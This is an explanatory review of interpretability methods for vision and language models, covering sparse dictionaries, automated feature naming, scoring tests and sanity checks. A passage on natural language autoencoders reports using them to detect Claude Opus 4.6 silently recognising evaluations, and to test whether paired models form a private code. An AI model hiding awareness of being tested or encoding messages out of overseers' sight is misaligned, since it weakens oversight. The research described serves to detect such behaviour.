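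The extra harmonics are partly another way of describing the neurons' narrow tuning, because any response narrower than a cosine contains some. Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why some curve neurons respond again when the curve is rotated by 180 degrees. To compare the neurons, the atoms and the block fairly, one could estimate the tilt from each and report the error in degrees.

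### Lighting and shadow

Fel and colleagues also looked for physical properties that vary continuously in DINOv3. They rendered twelve 3D objects, such as a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks of a BSF by how consistently each block's contribution changed with the lighting across all twelve objects.

One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked how much shadow the object cast. Both responded on every model, so they don't depend on which object is in the picture. As the sun moved around an object, the norm of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true brightness, whether the sun was 15 degrees above the horizon or directly overhead.

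We should expect some agreement, because Fel and colleagues chose the blocks for how well they followed the lighting. A test on objects that weren't used to choose the blocks would be stronger. The norm is also a single number, and a single atom could follow brightness too. The better argument for using a block is that its coordinates also arrange patches by brightness, whereas Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to need many atoms for different regions and intensities.

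### How much fidelity a task needs

Some tasks need less detail from an activation than others. Fel and colleagues measured this by rounding DINOv3's activations to coarser and coarser steps and passing them to fixed linear probes for three tasks. Image classification and segmentation (labelling the region each object covers) were almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation (judging how far away each part of a scene is) needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy.

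Fel and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2, with eight active per patch, and reached an R² of just over 0.88. If the same limits apply to DINOv2, this dictionary is good enough for classification and segmentation but slightly too coarse for depth estimation.

These limits are only a rough guide, because rounding adds a small error to everything, while a dictionary can omit one feature completely and preserve the rest. For example, if the tilt of small curves accounted for 0.5 per cent of the variance (an invented figure), a dictionary could omit tilt entirely and still have an R² of 0.995.

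The tasks also depend on different atoms. In the DINOv2 dictionary, classification uses a wide range of atoms, including some that respond everywhere except on the object. Segmentation relies on atoms for boundaries, and depth estimation relies on three groups of atoms for the visual cues to distance in a single image. Two dictionaries with the same R² could therefore be good for different tasks. Running the task on the reconstructed activations and measuring how much accuracy it loses is a safer test.

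### Aircraft parts and spider legs

Fine-grained recognition, such as telling similar aircraft or species apart, tests whether a dictionary contains small but important details. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of 70 aircraft families, and it identified 92.2 per cent of the test photographs correctly. An SAE with 8,192 atoms, trained on the classifier's last set of patch activations, reached an R² of 0.9978.

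Several atoms corresponded to recognisable parts. One responded to the struts between a biplane's wings, one to the windows of business jets, and another to the windows of airliners. Others mixed a part with its context. One atom responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engine, and only on the Boeing 737. Another responded mainly to the cockpits of old warplanes, but 78 per cent of its 50 strongest patches came from one aircraft family, the DHC-1.

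Even an almost perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each part has its own atom. The maps of where these atoms respond are also coarse, because the classifier's last layer divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Sharma concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several atoms and parts of the image.

In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to find physical traits in a large collection of insect and spider photographs. They train it on DINOv2 activations and look for atoms that respond relatively more often to one species than to its genus as a whole. They then draw boxes around the patches where these atoms respond and ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to describe what is inside. This produced 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images. Training BioCLIP,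 a model for images of living things, on these descriptions made it better at recognising species without labelled examples.

The boxes make the descriptions more specific. Without them, the vision-language model describes the head, thorax, abdomen and legs in general terms. With them, it describes only a leg, as thin, elongated, light brown and segmented. But the published examples give the same description for two spiders from different genera, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*. The atoms may well have picked out something distinctive about each leg, but the descriptions don't preserve it. Measurements of the leg's proportions and colour might have preserved it.

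### Similarity as people judge it

Researchers can also compare a description with the similarities that people notice. Martin Hebart and colleagues used a task in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out. From 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, they fitted 66 numbers for each object, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. If xᵢ is the list of numbers for object i, the probability that people pair i with j and reject k is

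P = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ)]

For example, suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "red". A strawberry is (1.5, 1), a banana is (1.5, 0) and a fire engine is (0, 1.5). People should choose the fire engine as the odd one out 63 per cent of the time, the banana 30 per cent and the strawberry 7 per cent. Removing the "food" dimension lowers the fire engine's share to 15 per cent, so "food" is the main reason for that choice. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) removes each of the 66 dimensions in turn to find the main reason for a human choice, and uses the results to train models that process images and text.

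Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same method to an older image classifier, VGG-16. In each set of three images, they paired the two with the most similar activations and treated the third as the odd one out. This gave 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people. Most of the human dimensions described what an object is or is for, such as food or technology. More of the network's dimensions described how an object looks, such as round or green, or mixed the two kinds of information.

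In a much larger comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that networks do share many dimensions about kinds of object. They fitted 50 dimensions to each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. They then asked people what the images with the highest values on each dimension had in common. For the dimensions that recurred most, raters judged 80 per cent of cases to be at least partly about the kind of object and found no clear pattern in 4 per cent. For those that recurred least, they found no clear pattern in 78 per cent.

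The unshared dimensions contributed about as much to each model's similarities as the shared ones. In the tenth of dimensions that recurred least, about 71 per cent of the variation was between photographs of the same kind of object. They therefore seem to record much of what distinguishes one photograph of a banana from another, even though people usually can't say what these dimensions represent. Some may be artefacts of the method, but repeated runs on the same model usually gave similar dimensions.

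Agreement with human similarity judgements is a weak test of fine detail, because nobody needs to notice a banana's exact shade to tell it from a fire engine. Even a model that can't see images can do well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Du and colleagues fitted 66 dimensions to the choices of ChatGPT-3.5, a text-only model, and found that they aligned strongly with the human dimensions.

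People's judgements also change with context, so there may be no fixed set of distances to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity can't be a distance, partly because people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still predict people's judgements very well if the weight of each dimension varies with the context.

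### Images that an encoder maps together

The opposite approach is to look for images that people can easily tell apart but an encoder places close together. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) did this for CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP (an angle of less than 18 degrees) but below 0.6 in DINOv2 (more than 53 degrees).

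They wrote simple questions about 150 of the pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent correctly. Most of the vision-language models tested, all from 2023 or early 2024, answered both questions about a pair correctly less often than they would have by guessing. Larger CLIP-style encoders did better on colour and on the state of objects, but not on the other seven kinds of detail, such as orientation and counting. On orientation, the best of ten encoders matched the images to their captions in only 4 of 15 pairs.

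*Learning to Group and Order* (2026) suggests that CLIP's similarities mostly reflect what language describes, such as the type of object, scene or style, while DINO's reflect more local appearance. Tong and colleagues searched for their pairs, so the pairs don't show how common such failures are. Their method also can't find details that DINOv2 misses.

Encoders still had this problem in 2026. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses image pairs with an average CLIP similarity of 0.95 whose differences people reliably notice. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests 17 encoders on finding which of four views doesn't fit the same scene, taking the view least similar to the others as each encoder's answer. The encoders were right 16.9 to 21.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and people scored 97 per cent. Embedding distance probably depends more on the camera angle than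 on whether two objects have swapped places.

Two images can have very similar embeddings that still preserve the difference between them. Suppose an encoder gives a photograph the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and its mirror image (0.9, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the second number has opposite signs, so a linear probe could use it to tell the images apart.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested for this in ten encoders trained on images and text. They used photographs in which one object is to the left or right of another. From each photograph's embedding they subtracted the embedding of its mirror image, then halved the result, which in the example above leaves (0, 0.1). Using this remainder, linear probes could tell left from right with 77 to 99 per cent accuracy, so the embeddings do contain the detail. But the usual method of comparing the full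 embeddings with captions did no better than chance, and when they searched through a million captions for each encoder, nine of the ten stayed close to chance.

In another experiment, most encoders' whole-image embeddings really did lack the detail. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background, with the first to the right of, below, to the left of or above the second. Probes on the whole-image embedding could tell almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. But for nine of the ten encoders, neither linear nor nonlinear probes could reliably tell which object was on which side. The embeddings of the individual patches were still enough to identify the correct arrangement out of four with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy.

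The loss happens in *pooling*, the step that combines the patch embeddings into one. Suppose the patches for a dog and a sofa have embeddings d and s. Their average is (d + s)/2 whichever is on the left. If we first multiply each embedding by its horizontal position, −1 for left and 1 for right, the sum is s − d when the dog is on the left and d − s when it is on the right. Real encoders often pool in more complicated ways, and their patch embeddings contain some positional information, but the problem is similar.

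Mostajabdaveh and Zhou store a summary of where things are in an image, calculated from its patches, alongside the usual embedding. In a collection of 118,287 images, this raised accuracy in telling left from right from 51–53 per cent to 81–96 per cent without retraining the encoders. It also helped with cluttered photographs, where probes on the usual embedding did no better than chance.

Which activations a researcher describes can therefore matter more than which dictionary they use. For most of these encoders, an SAE or BSF trained on whole-image embeddings of the pasted objects would be unlikely to recover which object was on the left, however many atoms it had. One trained on patches could preserve that information if the researcher also recorded each patch's position.

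## Naming a feature and testing the name

Researchers usually refer to a feature by a short description, such as "curves tilted by 20 degrees" or "Colorado". A person or a language model writes the description after looking at examples, and the description can be wrong in ways that the examples don't reveal. A good description lets someone predict how the feature will respond to inputs they haven't seen.

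### From examples to a tested description

The procedure is much the same for a neuron, an atom or a block:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record how strongly the feature responds to each. Keep examples from the whole range, including weak responses and none.
2. Show some of these examples to a person or a language model, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description to a judge, usually another language model, and ask it to predict the feature's response to new inputs.
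4. Score the predictions against the actual responses.
5. Look at the errors, revise the description and test it again on fresh inputs.

*NeuronScope* (2026) automates the last step for neurons in language models. Its agents sort the texts that activate a neuron into clusters, describe each cluster separately, and revise each description several times. For one neuron, this produced one description for causation and another for a use of prepositions.

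Networks such as CLIP pass information between image patches, so a feature can respond in one patch to something in another. Naming a feature from only the patches where it is strongest can therefore mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced which parts of an image drive an SAE feature's response. One feature was strongest on a patch of bare floor, but it responded only when the image contained both spilled pills and a frowning face. They named it "despair", though the strongest patch alone might have suggested "floor".

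They checked the method by starting with a blank image and adding patches one at a time from the original. Adding the patches they had traced restored the feature's response faster than adding the patches where the response was strongest. They also checked 100 features in each layer of CLIP for this kind of mismatch, which was rare in the early layers but affected about 14 per cent of features in layer 22.

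### Dogs and golden retrievers

Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 1,000 dogs, of which 100 are golden retrievers. A feature responds to 95 of the retrievers, 2 other dogs and 3 photographs without a dog. The 20 photographs that produce the strongest responses will probably all show golden retrievers, which fit "dog" just as well as "golden retriever". A researcher has to check how the feature responds to other dogs to choose between the two descriptions.

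*Recall* is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and *precision* is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. The table also gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on activating inputs and on non-activating ones, so a judge who always says yes gets 50 per cent.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy against all other photographs | Balanced accuracy against dogs that don't activate the feature |
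|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 97% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 48.5% |
| Golden retriever | 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 97.2% |

The name "dog" gives the wrong prediction for 903 of the 1,000 dogs. It still scores 93.9 per cent against all the other photographs, because few of them show dogs. Its score falls below chance only when the comparison consists of the dogs for which the prediction is wrong.

### How naming became automatic

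Network Dissection could only choose from a fixed list of labelled concepts. In 2022 Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which writes a free description of the image regions that activate a neuron. It looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of regions. The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions, and the second penalises ones, such as "object", that are common for any image. MILAN needs people to describe regions for its training. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published the following year, doesn't. It uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches each word on a long list, and picks the word whose matches best follow the neuron's outputs.

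Also in 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models, in the project that Cammarata had started. GPT-4 read excerpts along with a neuron's output for each token and wrote a description. It then used the description alone to predict the neuron's outputs for other excerpts. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to SAEs and promoted two tests that need less compute, detection and fuzzing.

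### What each test measures

| Test | What the judge gets besides the description | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whole texts or images | Say which ones activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Texts with some tokens marked | Say whether the marked tokens activate it |
| Simulation | A text split into tokens | Predict the strength at every token |
| Synthesis | Nothing | Write a new text that should activate it |

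The usual simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths across the pooled tokens of all the texts. It therefore mixes the ability to pick the right texts with the ability to pick the right tokens within them. For example, a feature might have strengths of 0, 0, 8, 0 on the four tokens of one text and 0 on all four tokens of another. A judge who predicts 2 for every token in the first text and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.38 without knowing which token activates the feature.

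Simulation can also favour broad descriptions. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for naming features, gives the example of a judge marking the word "stop" wherever it appears. The judge's marks can correlate strongly with the feature's activity even if the feature responds to "stop" only in certain contexts.

Synthesis puts more weight on precision. If a judge given the name "dog" generates a random picture of a dog, the picture will activate the retriever feature about one time in ten. But if the judge generates 20 pictures and researchers count only the best, at least one will activate the feature about 88 per cent of the time. The share of pictures that activate the feature is therefore more informative than the strongest response.

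In the 2024 work on SAEs, fuzzing scores agreed best with human scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### High scores without the description

A test supports a description only if the judge needs the description to score well. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for rules that could pass existing tests without using the description or the meaning of the text.

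Chen studied fuzzing tests from a public database for 500 SAE features in GPT-2 small. Texts that didn't activate a feature had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 in texts that did. The software marked only fairly strong responses in activating texts, but it counted even weak responses when choosing how many tokens to mark in the other texts. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating texts, got a balanced accuracy of 96.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that had judged the same tests.

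Simulation tests had a similar problem. The database cuts its excerpts around the strongest token, which was the exact middle token in 91.3 per cent of the activating examples. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's tests for GPT-2 XL instead mixed texts that strongly activated a neuron with random ones. On 400 of those neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. Predicting each text's true average strength for all its tokens, as in the example of two texts above, gave 0.288.

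This doesn't show that the judges relied on cues in the test's format or that the descriptions were uninformative. The score of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed when Chen gave activating and non-activating texts the same pattern of marks. For 49 features, Chen also cut new excerpts at random positions, so that guessing the middle token no longer worked. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of answers, then reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given descriptions shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019, respectively.

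The descriptions therefore contain information about which tokens activate a feature, although much less than one might infer from the original scores. Chen found no clear evidence that the flaws change which features score higher. Any score should be reported alongside the score for a shuffled description, which is an easy control to run.

### The same feature can get a different score

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable the scores are. They scored about 250 SAE features per experiment in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, with Pythia first. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score in every run, and a value of 0 or below means a feature's score in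 one run doesn't help predict its score in the next.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The model that writes the descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

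Simulation and detection scores depend on what a description means, since paraphrasing it changes them little. Fuzzing scores may agree best with human judgments, but paraphrasing the descriptions changes how features rank. All three scores depend heavily on which examples are in the test. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one random sample of examples overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

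Averages were steadier, with mean detection scores for Pythia ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. An average over hundreds of features can therefore be reasonably reliable even when individual scores aren't. But comparing dictionaries is still difficult, because the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the choice of examples accounted for 59 per cent.

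### Descriptions written by agents

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues reported much better results for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it, then used the descriptions in three tests.

In the detection test, a judge predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random, and the name "dog" also scored about 94 per cent against random photographs. For the Colorado neuron, "places in the American West" would probably do well too, since random passages seldom mention Utah or Wyoming. A harder test would use passages about those states, or passages that another judge considers a close match but that don't activate the neuron.

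The simulations were tested by how useful their predicted strengths were to the model. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting the simulated outputs in its place reverses some of the damage. The simulations reversed 73 per cent of the damage that could be reversed. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement reversed 8 of them, a typical simulation would reverse about 5.8.

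This measure improves on correlation by giving more weight to errors that affect the output, but it covers only strong responses. Tigges and colleagues say that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their outputs, so strong responses are a sensible place to start, though the remaining outputs may contain fine gradations.

For synthesis, the agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the texts are new, the agents can't have succeeded just by recognising familiar examples. The result shows that a description can lead to at least some inputs that strongly activate the neuron. Judging whether the description is too broad would also require knowing how many attempts failed.

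### Can people predict the response?

People can act as judges too. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people the images that activated a unit in InceptionV1 most and least, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more strongly. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time after seeing natural photographs and 82 per cent after seeing artificial images optimised to activate the unit, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

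This tests whether people have understood something about the unit without requiring them to describe it, since they might recognise a texture they couldn't put into words. But the two new images also came from opposite extremes, which makes the choice easy for the same reason that random text does. A participant who thinks the retriever feature detects dogs in general will correctly choose a golden retriever over a teapot. It would be more informative to have participants choose between a golden retriever and a Labrador, or between two images that both activate the feature but to different degrees.

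Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used the same kind of task in 2023 to compare nine image networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer networks was easier for people to predict than InceptionV1. This seems to conflict with Cammarata's view that modern architectures have cleaner neurons, but he retrained InceptionV1 with modern changes instead of testing the newer networks in Zimmermann's study. His retrained network would be worth testing the same way.

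### Names that change with the dataset

If the 10,000 photographs contained no dogs except golden retrievers, "dog" and "golden retriever" would both have a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 97 per cent, so no test on that collection could distinguish between the two names. If the collection contained no golden retrievers, the feature would respond to five photographs that have little in common, and a researcher might dismiss it as noise.

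In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could seem to represent different things in different datasets. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in each of several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another suggested a different one. They called this an "interpretability illusion" and traced it partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Shone and Dunlap list it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

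A description can work on one dataset and fail on another without being wrong. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the feature may be specific to one kind of text, such as computer code. But they also found unstable scores between the Pile and C4, two general collections where specialisation is a less likely explanation. The descriptions often stayed similar when their scores changed, so comparing descriptions wouldn't have revealed the instability.

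This is why testingthewaters asked which texts Tigges and colleagues had used. Their agents can write strongly activating texts, which partly protects against a narrow dataset because an agent can try inputs that the dataset lacks. But an agent will probably try only inputs that fit its current description, so it could miss a second, unrelated kind of input that also activates the feature.

### Describing a feature that varies

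The examples so far treat a feature as on or off, but a description of a feature such as a curve neuron also has to predict how strongly it responds. Suppose a neuron's response is 1 for curves tilted by 20 degrees and falls linearly to 0 at −25 and 65 degrees. The description "curves tilted between −25 and 65 degrees" would get a perfect detection score because it correctly predicts which curves activate the neuron, but it doesn't predict how strongly the neuron responds to each one.

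Simulation is only a slightly stricter test. A judge that predicts 1 inside that range and 0 outside it achieves a correlation of 0.88 with the actual responses to curves drawn every 15 degrees from −70 to 110. But it predicts the same value for every curve that activates the neuron, so it explains none of the variation among those curves. For example, it can't tell whether a curve at 20 degrees or one at 50 activates the neuron more.

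An adequate description gives the variable, the range over which the neuron responds, and the shape of the response. This neuron responds to the tilt of a curve between −25 and 65 degrees, and its response peaks at 20 degrees and falls evenly to zero on both sides. Listing properties that don't affect the response, such as brightness or colour, also helps. A researcher can then test the description by drawing curves at tilts that weren't used to write it and comparing the predicted response strengths with the actual ones, separately for strong and weak responses.

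*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron's response as a weighted sum of concepts. For the Titanic neuron with the invented outputs used earlier, the description would be 9 times "the Titanic" plus 3 times "another ocean liner" plus 1 times "a steam engine". This keeps the gradation that a single name would lose, and a judge can use it to predict how strongly the neuron will respond. It works better for resemblance to a few named things than for tilt, because a response that rises and then falls as the angle changes would need a separate concept for each small range of angles.

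When each atom in an SAE covers part of a variable's range, naming the whole group makes more sense than naming each atom. In Llama, one atom might respond to years ending in 7 and another to the 1980s. Separate names make these look like unrelated concepts, although both atoms help specify a year such as 1987. A better description would name the variable once and give a response curve for each atom. For a block, it would show how the coordinates relate to the variable. Plotting tuning curves supplies most of this information, but someone must first guess which variable to change.

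### Describing a whole activation in prose

It is also possible to skip separate features and describe a complete activation in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with a pair of language models made from copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

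‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. An SAE minimises the same error, but passes a list of strengths from one part to the other where this system passes text.

Choosing words is a discrete step, so the researchers can't train the verbaliser by passing the error back through the text. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so they first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an R² of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

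This objective doesn't require the words to have their usual meaning, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. R² fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly relies on the words' ordinary meaning.

During training, the descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers could expect the activation to contain certain information. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so they are better for comparing versions of the method than for showing that it is necessary.

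The main problem is that the descriptions often made false claims about the input, and how often they did so stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

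Researchers can check such claims against the input, but can't directly check claims about what the model has inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one indirectly, by looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned in its output that it might be under evaluation. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The method therefore seems to detect something real, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

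The descriptions are most useful for finding hypotheses that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A linear probe for "the user is Russian" might have found the same thing, but someone would have had to suspect it first.

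Prose is less suitable for measuring fine detail. The method scales every activation to the same length, which removes its overall strength, and the reconstructions still miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the method can't reveal the geometry of a model's representations. A reader might learn from a description that a line of text is nearly full, but not that the model represents the character count on a curve. The method also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a long text is impractical.

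### Reading activations as words

The *Jacobian lens* gives a much shorter description, a ranked list of words. It comes from the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on information that a model can report. Like Decoder-as-a-Probe, it approximates the rest of the network with a single linear step. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

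J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The matrix J records how a small change in the activation h_ℓ affects the final activation at the same token and at later ones, averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts brings out words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than words that matter only in a particular context.

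An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the output step directly to an activation from an earlier layer. This assumes that all layers use the same directions for the same words. Suppose the output directions are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "lamp", but the remaining layers swap the two numbers. An activation of (0.9, 0.2) then becomes (0.2, 0.9), which favours "lamp", although the logit lens would rank "spider" first. The Jacobian lens accounts for the swap and ranks "lamp" first.

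The Jacobian lens is meant to reveal intermediate steps that a model takes without writing them down. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", a model probably has to identify the spider first. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" during the count, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

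Shone and Dunlap also apply the lens to the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, and so name the neuron by its effect, such as "John". In their safety experiments, they choose neurons by combining the lens with automated descriptions and passages that strongly activate the neurons.

The readings are noisy in about the first third of a model's layers. In October 2026 Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and calculates a separate matrix for each group. It then combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

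The basic lens has only one direction per token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens to write. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the lens shows which variables a model represents, but not how the model computes them. The lens also finds only information in a form that the model is ready to put into words, which excludes most of the model's features. *J-Space*, a commentary on the same paper, discusses an experiment with Spanish text. Disrupting the lens's directions interfered with the model's ability to report or reason about the language, but the model could still process the text as Spanish.

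The lens may therefore miss many continuous features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line but rarely needs to output that number. A word list from the lens might contain nothing about the count, even where a probe could recover it.

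## Checking that a feature is real and that the network uses it

A feature can mislead even if its description passes every naming test, because those tests only check which inputs the feature responds to. The feature may come from the data or the fitting procedure, in which case an untrained network would have produced much the same one. Or the network may have learned the feature, but later layers may ignore it.

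| Check | What the researcher does | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Fits the same dictionary to a network with random weights | The feature doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| Random directions | Fixes part of the dictionary at random values | Almost any large dictionary would score as well |
| Removal | Deletes the feature and measures the output | The output doesn't depend on the feature |
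| Steering at normal strength | Sets the feature to a value it has on real inputs | The feature changes the output only at abnormal strengths |
| Comparison with a probe | Trains a simple classifier for the same task | The dictionary adds nothing for that task |

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on randomised copies. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others, they randomised everything except the trained token vectors. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 atoms from each SAE and scored the descriptions with fuzzing tests.

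In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so repeats of the same token had different vectors. Scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even a random network produces similar activations each time it receives the word "Paris", and most texts don't contain the word. An SAE can therefore learn an atom for "Paris" without any help from training. To measure how far atoms depend on single words, Heap and colleagues calculate the entropy

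H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the atom's total activation. An atom that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random copies it stayed low.

So the SAEs did find different features in trained networks, but the scores didn't reflect the difference. An atom for a single word needs more evidence than one that covers many phrasings of an idea. The problem also seems to depend on the model and the data. Random copies of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare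 as words are, so a random network has less sparsity in its input to pass on.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. The random rotation of AlexNet's axes in Network Dissection was an early baseline of this kind, and neurons easily outperformed the rotated directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions for SAEs, mainly SAEs with 73,728 atoms trained on Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the atoms stay at their random starting directions and only the encoder is trained. In the second, the encoder's directions stay random, while its thresholds and the atoms are trained. In the third, called "soft-frozen", everything is trained, but each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

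Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is fair for the soft-frozen version, which had an average description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and an R² of 0.79 against 0.85. But training can still move a soft-frozen atom a good deal. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any particular target t, so training can move the atom from r to 0.8r + 0.6t, which satisfies the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 with the target.

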